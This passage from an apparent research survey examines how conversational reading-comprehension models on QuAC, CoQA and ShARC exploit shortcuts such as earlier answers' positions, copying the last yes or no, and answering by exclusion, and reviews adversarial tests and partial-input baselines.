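BERT without marks also lost 7.9 points under masking (58.0 to 50.1), although nothing in its input shows which words were earlier answers. Part of that loss may come from using zeros as the mask. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) warns that setting an input to zero can create an input that never occurred in training, so the measured importance reflects how the model behaves on nonsense. Part may come from missing context, since a blanked sentence can also help a reader understand the sentences around it. Subtracting the drop without marks from the full model's drop, as before, leaves 3.1 points for BERT and nothing for FlowQA, whose version without marks lost slightly more than the full one (4.3 against 3.9). So BERT did use the text of earlier answers, but much of its loss probably has little to do with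 the masked words being earlier answers.

Masking earlier answers in the passage doesn't always hurt performance. SDNet without marks fell only from 75.7 to 75.6 on CoQA, because it also receives the earlier answers as text in front of the question, and masking the passage leaves that text intact. However, CoQA's blanks are only a few words long, while QuAC's can cover a whole sentence.

Hiding the positions of earlier answers hurt FlowQA far more than masking their words. It lost 16.3 points on QuAC and ended 6 points below the version trained with no history, even though it still had its computations from earlier turns. When FlowQA is trained without position marks, it scores 59.3 with the same information. The ordinary FlowQA evidently either hadn't learned to use that information as well or couldn't do so once the marks were gone. The missing marks may also have misled it. In training,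 a passage without marks usually meant that the conversation had just begun, and a model that had learned this would look for the answer in the wrong part of the text.

BERT's result is harder to interpret because BERT receives earlier answers only through the marks. Hiding the marks therefore removes both the last answer's position and its words. As one would expect, BERT's score of 54.9 is then about the same as its score with no history.

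On CoQA, hiding the positions of earlier answers lowered FlowQA's score by 0.2 points, while masking their words lowered it by 5.7. This is better evidence than the repeat attack that FlowQA doesn't depend on position there, because the test works whether or not two answers share a sentence. The same architecture thus learned to depend heavily on position from one dataset and hardly at all from the other.

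### Shuffling the sentences of CoQA

The story about Cotton helps explain why shuffling CoQA's sentences lowered the scores of FlowQA and SDNet by only 5 to 6 points. The shuffled version begins with "What are you doing, Cotton?!" and ends with "Once upon a time", but the sentence that says what colour she is and where she lives is intact, so a model can still answer questions about both.

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, found nearly the same thing with a larger version of BERT. Its F1 on CoQA fell only from 77.4 to 72.2 when they shuffled the passage's sentences, so the model seldom needed them in order. F1 fell to 53.0 when they shuffled the words within each sentence, and to 29.8 when they shuffled all the words in the passage.

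Sugawara and colleagues also explain that if even one model answers a question correctly from a shuffled passage, the question doesn't require the original order. A model's failure proves less, because another model might still succeed. The shuffling results therefore mainly tell us about CoQA. They don't show whether FlowQA can follow a story from one sentence to the next, because most of CoQA's questions don't require it.

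Shuffling sentences destroys the order of events and the link between a "she" and the name in the sentence before, but a reader can still combine two facts in whatever order they appear. BERT kept 84% of its score on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions are meant to require facts from more than one paragraph, after Sugawara and colleagues shuffled the sentences. Chiang and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they describe shuffling as removing the information that crosses sentences.

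Shuffling QuAC passages also seems to have little effect on model performance, but the evidence doesn't establish whether models rely on the previous answer's position. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained BERT on QuAC's questions without the conversation history, and its F1 fell from 33.3 to 32.4 when they shuffled the passages. They concluded from their shuffling results that models don't rely on simple cues like position. But their model was never told where the previous answer was, so it couldn't use that position as a cue.

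### Is repeated text a fair test?

The repeat attack produces text that nobody would write, which is an obvious objection to it. Some of the copies aren't whole sentences. In the attacked version of the passage about Gardner and the paranormal, the phrase "prayers to influence the physical world" appears three times in a row. A person would probably find this odd and answer the question anyway, but Chiang and colleagues didn't test people on the attacked passages.

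The best evidence against this objection comes from the models without marks. They read the same odd passages but lost only 1.5 to 2.4 points on QuAC. If strange text were the main problem, they should have lost about as many points as the other models, as they did on CoQA.

The control is imperfect because it assumes that, apart from position, repetition harms models with and without marks equally. Only the models with marks receive the unusual combination of a marked sentence followed by an unmarked copy, which could itself affect their performance. A model could also choose the copy through a shortcut based on words instead of position. For a question like "Anything else?", it might select the unmarked text that most resembles the last answer, which would be the copy.

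The other evidence suggests that FlowQA relied on the positions of earlier answers. Hiding the marks lowered its score sharply, while masking the words did not, and Chiang and colleagues found that under attack it tended to choose the next span. BERT instead often gave an implausible answer or predicted that there was none, as it did for Gardner, although the right answer was still in the passage word for word. Chiang and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned to search only near the last answer and could not find the right one when the next sentence was wrong. Confusion from the unusual input would produce the same mistakes, so BERT's 6.8 points are a less certain measure of position-following than FlowQA's 8.7.

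### Later uses of the attack

The attack seems to have had little follow-up. *On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering* compared marking methods in five settings, including small training sets, new domains and conversations with wrong answers, but did not test passages with repeated text. It is therefore unclear how much its best method, which writes numbered marks into the passage, depends on the next answer being close by.

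Searches found no use of the repeat attack on a large language model. Trying it would take little work, because Chiang and colleagues published the attacked QuAC and CoQA files and the scripts that produce them. But the test would need some changes, because a chat model isn't given marks showing where earlier answers are in the passage. It has to find the last answer by matching its words to the passage, and after the attack those words occur twice. A model that continued from the second copy would reach the right sentence even if it relied on position as much as FlowQA did.

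The closest experiment on current models, in Jain and Vedam's *CUE-R* (2026), used single questions rather than conversations. Qwen-3 8B and GPT-5.2 received five retrieved passages with each question, and one passage was then removed, replaced or duplicated. Removing or replacing it did substantial harm. Duplicating it often left the answer unchanged but still affected how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Because the models had no last answer to follow, this experiment resembles Chiang and colleagues' control more than their attack, and it suggests that extra copies alone do modest damage. However, *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) describes cases in which repeating an assertion in the prompt changed a language model's answer.

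A version for chat models would therefore still need a control, such as the same repetitive passage without the conversation, and would have to account for default answers like BERT's "no answer". In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When they deleted all the nouns from MNLI, a standard test set, the share of items to which GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer rose from 38% to 65%. Correcting for this shift reduced its loss of accuracy from 28.2 points to 20.9.

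A chat model whose accuracy holds up under the attack might still not be following the conversation. In the same experiments, when nouns were removed, systems that answered without first reasoning kept 36 to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 14 to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had set out to fool strong models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that holding up under such a change is better evidence about the benchmark than about the model, because it depends on which cues the change leaves in place. The repeat attack disturbs only one cue in QuAC, the distance between answers, and leaves the others.

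## Copying the last yes or no in conversations about rules

A model can guess the next answer from the content of an earlier answer as well as from its position. The clearest example is ShARC, a dataset in which a user asks whether a written rule applies to them and the system can ask for missing facts before it answers. Very often, the right final answer is the last yes or no the user gave.

### Four possible responses to a question about a rule

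*Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading* (Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues, 2018) introduced ShARC, which is built from 948 short rule texts on matters such as benefits, grants and traffic law. Unlike in CoQA, the conversation history consists of the system's questions and the user's replies. The system also receives the rule, the user's original question and sometimes a few sentences of background about the user. It can answer yes, no or "irrelevant" (the rule has nothing to do with the question), or ask about a fact it still needs.

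Suppose Mira, from the bakery passage, asks whether she can get a repair grant, and the rule reads:

> You can get a repair grant if all of the following apply:
> * you rent your premises
> * you employ fewer than ten people
> * a flood damaged your shop

The system asks Mira whether she rents, and she says yes. It then asks whether she employs fewer than ten people, and she says no. Because the rule requires all the conditions, the answer is no, and the flood no longer matters. If the rule said "any" instead of "all", and Mira owned the building but had only five staff, she would reply no and then yes, and the answer would be yes. The table shows the right response at various points under each version of the rule.

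| Replies so far | "All of the following" | "Any of the following" |
|---|---|---|
| yes | ask about the next condition | yes |
| no | no | ask about the next condition |
| yes, no | no | already over |
| no, yes | already over | yes |
| yes, yes, yes | yes | already over |
| no, no, no | already over | no |

In a finished conversation, the final answer always matches the last reply. An "all" rule ends at the first no or once every reply has been yes, and an "any" rule ends at the first yes or once every reply has been no.

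The way Saeidi and colleagues collected the data strengthened the link between the last reply and the final answer. A crowd worker played the assistant, and a program played the user, replying yes or no at random to keep workers from favouring yes. Other workers then filled in the branches that the random replies had missed. If both replies to a closing question led to the same final answer, Saeidi and colleagues treated the question as redundant or mislabelled and had that part annotated again, so the last reply in a full conversation decides the outcome by design.

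The user's last reply can decide the outcome and still be the opposite of the right answer. If the rule says that people who live abroad can't get the grant, a yes to "Do you live abroad?" means the answer is no. The background can also cause a mismatch, because workers wrote it from part of a finished conversation and ShARC then leaves those turns out of the history. If Mira's background mentions her five staff, the history under the "any" rule may contain only her no about renting, while the right answer is yes.

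### Verma and colleagues' patterns and program

Verma, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Conversational QA*, measured regularities in ShARC. In 74.6% of training cases whose answer is yes or no, the answer matches the user's last reply. The system also becomes less likely to ask another question as the conversation goes on, because a rule has a limited number of conditions.

The system's questions also often follow the order of the text. In 62.8% of the bulleted-list cases that Verma and colleagues could check, the next reference question is about the first bullet not yet covered. The rule does not require this order, but a system can do well by asking about the next unused bullet, which is a simple form of exclusion.

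The last pattern is that when a case has neither background nor history, the answer is "irrelevant" 66.67% of the time. Saeidi and colleagues made the irrelevant cases by pairing a rule with a random question written for a different document, so these cases had no conversation history.

To find out how far such patterns go, Verma and colleagues wrote a short program by hand. It works as follows:

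1. If there is no history and no background, and the question shares few words with the rule, answer "irrelevant".
2. Otherwise, if the rule has more clauses than the system has asked questions, take the next clause, put "Are you" in front and a question mark at the end, and ask that.
3. Otherwise, repeat the user's last reply.

The program never checks whether a rule says "all" or "any". If Mira's first reply is no, the program counts three clauses and one question, so it asks about her staff. This question is right for the "any" rule and wrong for the "all" rule.

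Even so, the program chose the right one of the four responses in 63.74% of the 2,270 development cases. The neural models scored only slightly higher, with 65.95% for BiSon, 67.63% for E3 and 68.63% for BERT-QA. These figures are micro accuracies, the share of all cases that a system gets right. On macro accuracy, which averages the accuracies for the four kinds of response, the program scored 71.25%, slightly above BiSon's 70.79%. Saeidi and colleagues put human accuracy at 93.9% on the slightly easier choice between yes, no and a further question.

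Similar scores don't prove that two systems use similar methods, since each can be right about two thirds of the time on different cases. The original ShARC paper already included a rule-based baseline that used this cue, the last reply, along with checks for "and", "or" and negation. The baseline scored 79.1% on cases without background, while a convolutional neural network scored 67.7%.

### Shuffling the history

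Verma and colleagues then gave each development case with more than one question in its history a 50% chance of having its question-and-reply pairs shuffled. This altered 468 of the 2,270 cases. Under the "all" rule, for example, Mira's replies might change from yes then no to no then yes. The correct answer is still no, because the order of her replies doesn't affect whether she qualifies for the grant. A system that copies the last reply, however, would now answer yes.

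They also built a modified dataset, ShARC-Mod, for training and testing. They changed just under half of the cases by shuffling the history, the rule's bullets or both, or by adding random background to irrelevant cases that had none. The table shows micro accuracy on the development set before and after shuffling the history, for models trained on each version.

| System | Trained on ShARC: original | Shuffled | Drop | Trained on ShARC-Mod: original | Shuffled |
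|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | 63.74 | 58.46 | 5.28 | | |
| BERT-QA | 68.63 | 63.39 | 5.24 | 66.52 | 66.26 |
| E3 | 67.63 | 63.52 | 4.11 | 62.86 | 63.22 |
| BiSon | 65.95 | 61.45 | 4.50 | 57.31 | 57.00 |

Shuffling doesn't change the number of questions asked or the background, so the program's first two steps work as before and its whole loss, about 120 cases, comes from copying. BERT-QA lost about 119, BiSon 102 and E3 93. The neural models therefore lost nearly as many cases as a system known to copy, which is better evidence of copying than their similar scores on ordinary conversations. The loss is striking for E3, which was designed to extract the conditions from a rule and work out which ones the conversation has settled.

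Verma and colleagues concede that some shuffled conversations would be unlikely in real life. An assistant applying an "all" rule would have stopped at Mira's no, so "no, yes" would never occur. If the first reply was no and the assistant asked another question, a sensible reader can therefore infer that the rule is probably an "any" rule, and that the answer after a yes is yes. Saeidi and colleagues found that in 13% of the cases they sampled, no key phrase shows whether the conditions are alternatives, so the assistant's behaviour could help. A model that reasoned this way would fail the shuffled test without blindly copying the last reply. This inference is much harder to justify when the rule explicitly says "all of the following".

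Copying the last yes or no can also be justified. An assistant that stops as soon as the answer is settled always stops at the reply that settled it, so repeating that reply is the logically correct last step for most rules. Verma and colleagues accept that the pattern reflects real conversations. But a system must read the rule to know when to stop and whether a yes counts for or against the user, so one that copies only at the right moments has worked out some of the rule. The program hasn't, so it keeps asking Mira questions after the answer is settled.

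A fairer test of copying might use the 25.4% of yes/no cases in which the answer naturally differs from the last reply. These conversations don't need to be altered, but Verma and colleagues don't report the models' scores on them separately.

### What training on ShARC-Mod changed

After training on ShARC-Mod, all three models scored about the same on original and shuffled conversations. They could evidently learn to use the replies in any order, but had not done so on the original data, which did not require it. But part of the earlier drop may have occurred because the shuffled conversations were unlike anything in training, as with Hooker and colleagues' damaged photographs.

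The models also did worse on the original conversations than before, by 2.1 points for BERT-QA, 4.8 for E3 and 8.6 for BiSon. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models had "been merely exploiting patterns". "Merely" is too strong for BERT-QA, which kept most of its accuracy. But this doesn't show that BERT-QA uses the rules, because ShARC-Mod keeps much of the original pattern. If Mira's three replies are all yes, the last one is yes in any order, and shuffling never changes the number of questions asked.

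ShARC-Mod is still the better test of the two. The program's score fell to 56.52% on the ShARC-Mod development set, while BERT-QA, trained on the modified data, scored 66.04%. BERT-QA's lead over the program grew from 4.9 points to 9.5.

BiSon's large loss has a different cause, which ShARC's official scoring would hide. Besides accuracy, ShARC scores the wording of the system's questions by BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference. The official scorer computes BLEU only on cases where both the reference and the system ask a question, so a system that asked one perfect question and otherwise guessed yes or no would get a BLEU score of 100.

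Verma and colleagues corrected this by counting every case in which the reference is a question, so that a system scores close to zero if it gives a final answer instead. They also accepted questions about any bullet not yet covered, since the reference order is arbitrary. On the original data, BiSon scored 54.06 with the extra references alone and 14.25 with the penalty as well. After training on ShARC-Mod, it scored 73.54 without the penalty and 1.28 with it, so it had almost stopped asking questions when it should.

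The program had the highest official BLEU score of the four systems, 47.57. One rule in the development set lists goods that a business can sell to charities without charging VAT, a sales tax. The reference question asks whether the item is equipment for making "talking" books and newspapers. In its second step, the program would ask the user, "Are you equipment for making 'talking' books and newspapers?", which shares most of its words with the reference question.

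### Language models on ShARC

Later work has often removed the conversation. *Cross-Policy Compliance Detection via Question Answering* (2021) keeps a yes or no label only where the history was empty, and relabels the other cases as lacking information. Puerto, Tutek and colleagues (2024) also separated ShARC's questions from its dialogues in *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs*, to test reasoning about conditions. These versions contain no last reply to copy, so they prevent the shortcut but can't show whether a model would use it.

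Three studies from 2025 and 2026 used the full task and reported results on all 8,276 test cases. Among earlier trained systems, the best was BiAE, a 2023 model that scores 77.9%.

Erwin, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering*, had Llama 3 70B break each rule into yes/no conditions and write a logical formula that combines them. Ordinary code then computes the answer. Each condition is true, false or "maybe", ranked false < maybe < true, and

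A and B = min(A, B), A or B = max(A, B).

If Mira has said yes and then no under the "all" rule, the result is min(true, false, maybe) = false, and the answer is no. If she has only said no under the "any" rule, the result is max(false, maybe, maybe) = maybe, and the system asks another question. The minimum is the same in any order, so this last step can't give extra weight to the most recent reply.

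The formula may be wrong. When Llama received the conditions, it wrote a correct formula for about 92% of 193 annotated rules, but for only 40 to 45% when it also had to find the conditions. The whole system scored 79.0% on the development set and 70.2% on the test set. Erwin and colleagues cite the patterns in ShARC and argue that their approach is "partly shielded" from them because they didn't fine-tune Llama on the task. This is plausible, since a model can't learn a dataset's patterns from examples it hasn't trained on. But they didn't test the system on the shuffled conversations, and a general model could have its own tendency to repeat whatever the user said last.

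Gann and Gertz (2026), in *NeSy-RAG*, asked language models for the answer directly. GPT-5 mini scored 69.9% and gpt-oss 20B, a smaller open model, scored 64.1%. The smaller model was right on 77% of the cases whose answer is yes and 85% of those whose answer is no, but on only 23% of those that call for another question. A system that copied the last reply too early would make errors like these, as would one that answered yes or no too readily instead of asking another question. Shuffling the replies would help distinguish the two.

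The third study, *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026), reports 68.23% accuracy for a hosted model called JEV when it chose the response directly. Accuracy was 67.70% when JEV instead answered roughly three narrow questions per case and a decision tree combined the answers. The tree makes each decision easy to inspect, but Gao and colleagues chose its branches to fit ShARC's training labels, so it could have picked up some of the dataset's patterns.

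None of the three studies reports results on shuffled histories or on ShARC-Mod, although anyone can download the modified data from Hugging Face as *SharcModified*. The models they test are also much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026. Their scores are close to those of BERT-QA and E3, but this tells us little about whether the newer models copy the last yes or no.

The scores need careful interpretation. Erwin and colleagues judged 36% of 160 errors by their system to be borderline cases where its response could count as correct. Many reference answers rely on unstated assumptions, for instance that a user who asks about VAT is selling to a charity. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found two development cases with identical visible input but different reference answers. One answer is "no" and the other is a question about the user's status. The fact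 that justifies the "no" is in an "evidence" field that ShARC doesn't normally show to models. Gann and Gertz included that field in their input, which may have raised their scores. Xiao and Cai also note that the released archive contains the test set's answers, so a language model may have seen them in training.

One step in Gao and colleagues' tree bears directly on copying. When the background confirms none of the conditions and a requirement is still open, the tree uses JEV to check whether the rule lists alternatives. If JEV outputs yes, the tree returns another question for the user, which was right in 403 of 688 test cases (58.6%). If JEV outputs no, the tree returns the answer no, which was right in 229 of 445 (51.5%). Both rates are better than guessing among the four possible responses, but they are low for a step that decides so many cases.

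A more direct test would take a conversation in which Mira has said no once and change "all" to "any" in her rule. Her last reply would stay the same and the conversation would still be natural, but the right response would change from "no" to another question. ExtraShARC (Ramos and Lipani, 2024), which adds counterfactual variants of ShARC's cases, might supply such pairs. Gao and colleagues mention this dataset but don't use it in their experiments.

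## Answering by exclusion

The hand-written ShARC program asks about the next clause that the conversation hasn't covered, so it uses the history to cross things off. A model can do the same with answers, in three steps:

1. Find the candidates in the passage that fit the type of answer the question asks for, such as people for "who" or dates for "when".
2. Drop the candidates that the history already contains as answers.
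3. Choose from the rest, at random or by some other cue.

Take another invented passage:

> Three people work in the new bakery. Asha runs the till. Ben drives the van, and Carla decorates the cakes.

Someone asks who drives the van (Ben), who decorates the cakes (Carla) and then who runs the till. Asha is the only name left, so a model can answer the third question using only the word "who" from it, without reading what anyone does. The position cue would not help here, because no name follows Carla's and the nearest one is Ben's.

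Earlier work has used both of the first two steps as explicit rules. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (2017) builds simple baselines on the heuristic of choosing a span that has the right type and is close to important words from the question. *Quasar* (2017) includes a baseline that returns the candidate that occurs most often in the retrieved text, and a variant that first drops any candidate named in the question.

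### How often the guess is right

Suppose the passage has n candidates of the right type, the history has used k of them, and the right answer is equally likely to be any of the others. A guess by exclusion then succeeds with probability 1/(n − k). In the bakery example, this probability is 1/3, then 1/2, then 1. Over a conversation that uses every name once, the expected number of right answers is 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or about 1.8 out of three.

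| Candidates | Guessing without the history | Exclusion after two answers | Exclusion, average over the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 100% | 61% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 46% |
| 10 | 10% | 12.5% | 29% |

These figures assume a gold history. If the history wrongly gave Asha as the van driver, exclusion would cross off the wrong name.

They also assume that answers never repeat. If the next answer repeats an earlier one with probability r, exclusion succeeds with probability (1 − r)/(n − k), which beats the 1/n chance of a blind guess only when r is less than k/n. If people chose whom to ask about at random, regardless of earlier questions, r would equal k/n and exclusion would do no better than guessing. Exclusion helps only because people tend not to ask for the same answer twice. That tendency is probably weaker in a story with one main character, who may be the answer to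 several "who" questions, than in a list of staff.

Sometimes a passage contains only one candidate answer, so a model has nothing to exclude. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a SQuAD passage about a cyberattack on Sony Pictures that contains a single date. BiDAF returned that date when the question was cut to the word "When". Given only the first two words of each question, BiDAF scored at least 50 F1 on 22.4% of SQuAD questions, though some of these successes may come from word patterns near the answer.

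### When elimination is good reading

Some questions require the reader to drop a candidate already used. In the conversation about Mira and Tom, answering "What did the other one do?" means dropping Mira, and "Who else?" works the same way. A passage can also justify exclusion. For example, it may state that three employees, Asha, Ben and Carla, each do a different job: running the till, driving the van or decorating the cakes. If it also states that Ben drives and Carla decorates, then Asha must run the till, even if no sentence says so.

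*TVShowGuess* (Sang, Mou and colleagues, 2022) presents a task with such a guarantee. A system reads a scene from a television script with the main characters' names removed, and has to match a list of names to the anonymous speakers. In one scene from *Friends*, the names are Joey, Rachel and Ross. One speaker hands Rachel a coffee, and another replies, "Thank you Joey." Someone who has never seen the programme can infer that the third speaker is Ross.

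Two researchers annotated 318 characters in 105 scenes and marked exclusion as required evidence in 8.61% of cases from *Friends* and 22.52% from *The Big Bang Theory*. Sang and colleagues define exclusion as "neither evidence nor inference", which seems too harsh, since once we know who the other two characters are, it follows logically that the third is Ross. Their models did worst on these cases, which is unsurprising because they predicted each speaker independently and so could not use one identification to make another.

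The solver in this task has to identify Joey and Rachel before eliminating them. In a conversation with a gold history, the earlier answers already identify the candidates that the model can eliminate.

Unless each answer is guaranteed to be used only once, exclusion is only a habit of not repeating answers. Nothing in the original bakery passage limits Ben to one job, so he might also lock up at night.

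### Three ways to tell the habit from reading

We can test for the habit by changing the third turn of the conversation, after Ben and Carla have both been answers.

| Change | Question | Right answer | Answer by exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Who runs the till? | Asha | Asha |
| Add "Ben also locks up at night" | Who locks up? | Ben | Asha |
| Add "Dev owns the building" | Who runs the till? | Asha | Asha or Dev |
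| Replace "Asha runs the till" with "Asha started in May" | Who runs the till? | Cannot answer | Asha |

The question about locking up gives the clearest result because its answer repeats an earlier one. A model that excludes names already given as answers will always get it wrong, whereas guessing among all three names would be right a third of the time, so accuracy well below a third would be hard to explain by ignorance alone. Researchers should also ask the question at the start of a conversation, to check that the model can answer it before any names have been given as answers.

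With n candidates, k of them already used, adding an unused candidate lowers the chance of success by exclusion from 1/(n − k) to 1/(n − k + 1). In the bakery example, the chance falls from 100% to 50%. With ten candidates and two used, it falls only from 12.5% to 11.1%, which would be very hard to detect, so this test works best when only one candidate remains. An extra name might also distract a model that does read the passage. A fair comparison would add a sentence of the same length about Ben, which adds as much text but leaves Asha as the only unused name.

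Removing the supporting fact tests whether the model needs it. In CoQA the correct response would then be "unknown", which Reddy and colleagues specify has no evidence span. But few CoQA questions are unanswerable, so a model trained on the dataset may name someone because it has had little training in answering "unknown". Asking the question without the history helps distinguish this from exclusion. A model that just rarely answers "unknown" should not favor Asha in particular, whereas a model that answers by exclusion should choose Asha only when the history rules out the other two.

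We can also use the same edited passage to distinguish the habit from valid elimination. If we add the sentence saying that each of the three does one job (the till, the van or the cakes), Asha becomes the right answer again. A good reader should switch from "unknown" to "Asha", while a model that excludes out of habit would say "Asha" both times. Without that sentence, a chat model might reply that the passage doesn't say but that Asha seems likely, which should be accepted as a sensible answer.

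### Evidence from conversational reading

There seem to be no direct measurements of answering by exclusion. Searches found no study that tests for it on CoQA or QuAC, though they were not exhaustive.

The closest remark is about GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues gave it CoQA passages and conversation histories without training it on the dataset. It scored 55 F1, matching or beating three of four baseline systems that had been trained on CoQA's questions. After "some inspection" of its answers, Radford and colleagues suggested that it often used simple heuristics, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document, but they gave no count. They described only how GPT-2 found candidates of the right type, and did not report whether it avoided names that had already been answers.

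The repeat attack of Chiang and colleagues offers a little evidence about QuAC. A model that rejected any candidate worded the same as an earlier answer would skip the inserted copy, but FlowQA tended to choose it. So FlowQA doesn't seem to exclude by wording, or at least not strongly enough to outweigh the effect of position.

A model could still rule out earlier answers by their position, because the marks on them show which text has been used even when the words underneath are blanked out. Some of the benefit that models got from positions alone may therefore come from avoiding text that has already been used. This would be less useful on CoQA, since a name usually occurs several times in a story, and blanking out one mention doesn't show which of the other names to avoid.

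Artificial training data could teach models to exclude earlier answers more thoroughly than human conversations do. *CoHS-CQG* (2022) describes a system that generates conversations about a passage and discards any answer span identical to one from an earlier turn, so that the questions stay informative. In such conversations r is zero for identical spans, so a model trained on them would never be penalised for excluding a span that had already been an answer.

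### Do chat models avoid their earlier answers?

Chat models can avoid repeating their earlier answers when nothing else determines the answer. *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models the same multiple-choice questions 30 times, either in separate conversations or in consecutive turns of one conversation. When GPT-4o had to pick a random digit in separate conversations, it chose 7 about 70% of the time. In a single conversation, where it could see its previous picks, it chose each digit about equally often. Across random-choice questions, the share of the option it chose most often fell from 0.77 in separate conversations to 0.29 in a single conversation.

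Varying the answer is appropriate when someone keeps asking for a random choice, so the factual questions are more relevant to reading. On easy ones, the models kept giving the correct answer however often it had already appeared. On hard ones, GPT-4o's top answer fell from 0.68 to 0.39, although the right answer never changed. If conversational reading works similarly, exclusion should appear mainly where the passage leaves a model unsure, and a test made only of easy questions could miss it. But these experiments didn't include a passage, and repeating a question may itself suggest that the last answer was wrong.

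*AMEL* (2026) reports the opposite tendency. When 12 models judged many items in one conversation, their later verdicts shifted towards whichever verdict had been more common earlier. The effect was small but statistically significant in 10 of the models, and five earlier turns had as much influence as fifty. One difference is that many items can deserve the same verdict, whereas a random choice invites variety. A test of conversational reading should therefore check whether models repeat earlier answers as well as whether they avoid them, because a model that repeats Carla's name when the answer is Asha is also relying on the history instead of the passage.

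### Indirect evidence from multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice studies show whether models can choose by elimination, but they are only indirect evidence about conversations, because the options are provided and usually none of them has been the answer to an earlier question.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the options from multiple-choice questions without the questions. All of them beat random guessing. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. The researchers then sorted 180 reasoning traces by strategy. One was to discard options that are false whatever the question is, as in a trace that rejected an option because spiders don't eat grass.

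This kind of elimination depends on knowledge of the world, unlike crossing off a name because it has been used. It also wasn't clearly effective, since reasoning traces that described it were not significantly more likely to end in the right answer. The written reasoning may not fully reflect how a model reached its choice, and Balepur and colleagues treat it as "soft evidence".

Their most useful example for conversational reading involves a leftover option. The hidden question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also correct, the model chose the glass bottle. Changing the options exposed the strategy, and adding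 Dev to the bakery might do the same.

They also added "I don't know" to the options, which changed accuracy on ARC by less than five percentage points for each of six models. However, the prompt had told the models to use "any strategy necessary". With a more standard prompt, Gemini and GPT-5 scored slightly lower, mainly because they declined to answer more often. A test that removes the supporting fact should therefore tell the model that it may say the passage doesn't contain the answer.

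A model that chooses the right answer without seeing the question isn't always taking a shortcut, because it may have worked out what the question was. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore flags a shortcut only if models choose the right option and fail to reconstruct the question. GPT-5 compared the reconstructed questions with the originals, and the results agreed with human labels in 82% of cases. This rule would be lenient in a conversation, because after questions about the van and the cakes, a model could easily guess that the next one is about the till. But to guess that, it must at least have read that someone runs a till, which a model that only collects names has not done.

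Kawabata and Sugawara (2023), in *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*, tested whether models know why wrong answers are wrong. They had people write a reason for accepting or rejecting each option in 943 questions based on graduate admission exams. They then used these reasons to make 3,003 further questions, each about why one option should be accepted or rejected.

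| | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Why the right option is right | 90.0% | 93.0% |
| Why a wrong option is wrong | 59.1% | 78.9% |

The questions about wrong options contain more negation, which might have confused the models. So Kawabata and Sugawara removed those questions and instead asked InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, to match each option to its reason. It succeeded for 89.7% of right options and 31.5% of wrong ones, compared with 25% for guessing. These models evidently didn't reach their answers by soundly ruling out the alternatives.

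Answering without ruling out the alternatives isn't necessarily a fault. If the passage says that Asha runs the till, a reader can answer without considering why it isn't Ben. Exam questions that ask for the *best* option do require a comparison. The models in this study are also several generations old.

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 newer models, including GPT-5.2, by asking them to list every option they thought was wrong. A model scored the share of wrong options it eliminated, or zero if it eliminated the right one. This test changed the models' ranking more than rewording the ordinary prompt did, so the ability to eliminate wrong answers is at least partly separate from the ability to choose the right one. The study also checked whether models eliminated answers they had chosen under ordinary scoring. Smaller models and those that didn't reason first tended to be less consistent.

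The same request would work in a conversation. After the first two bakery questions, we could ask the model who the passage rules out as the person running the till, and why. If it rules out Ben because he drives the van, it has assumed that nobody does two jobs, which the passage doesn't state.

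## Answering without the question or without the passage

A model that answers "Who runs the till?" by exclusion needs only the first word of the question. To measure how well a model can score by guessing, researchers use partial-input baselines, which are models that never see some necessary part of the input, such as the question or the passage. If such a model still scores well, many of the dataset's answers can be guessed without the missing part.

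### What a partial-input baseline measures

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, argued that every reading comprehension dataset should come with question-only and passage-only baselines. They withheld the question by pairing each passage and its answer with a randomly chosen question, and withheld the passage by replacing it with random words and scattering the candidate answers among them. The network still received text in the usual form, but part of it was useless for finding the answer.

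Each question in the Who-did-What dataset is the first sentence of a news article with a person's name removed. The system has to choose the missing name using a second article about the same events. There are 3.5 candidates on average, so a random guess is right roughly 29% of the time. One network was right 67.0% of the time with both the question and the second article, 52.2% without the question, and 41.8% without the second article. The version without the question kept (52.2 − 29) ÷ (67.0 − 29), or about 61%, of the full network's advantage over guessing.

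That percentage describes the dataset. It doesn't mean that the full network guessed 61% of its answers. The two versions could both be right on as many as 52.2% of the questions or as few as 19.2% (the amount by which 67.0 and 52.2 together exceed 100). Even where both are right, the full network may have used the question. In the passage about Mira and Tom, a model without the question might guess York because it is the only place anyone moves to, but a good reader asked where Tom went would also answer York.

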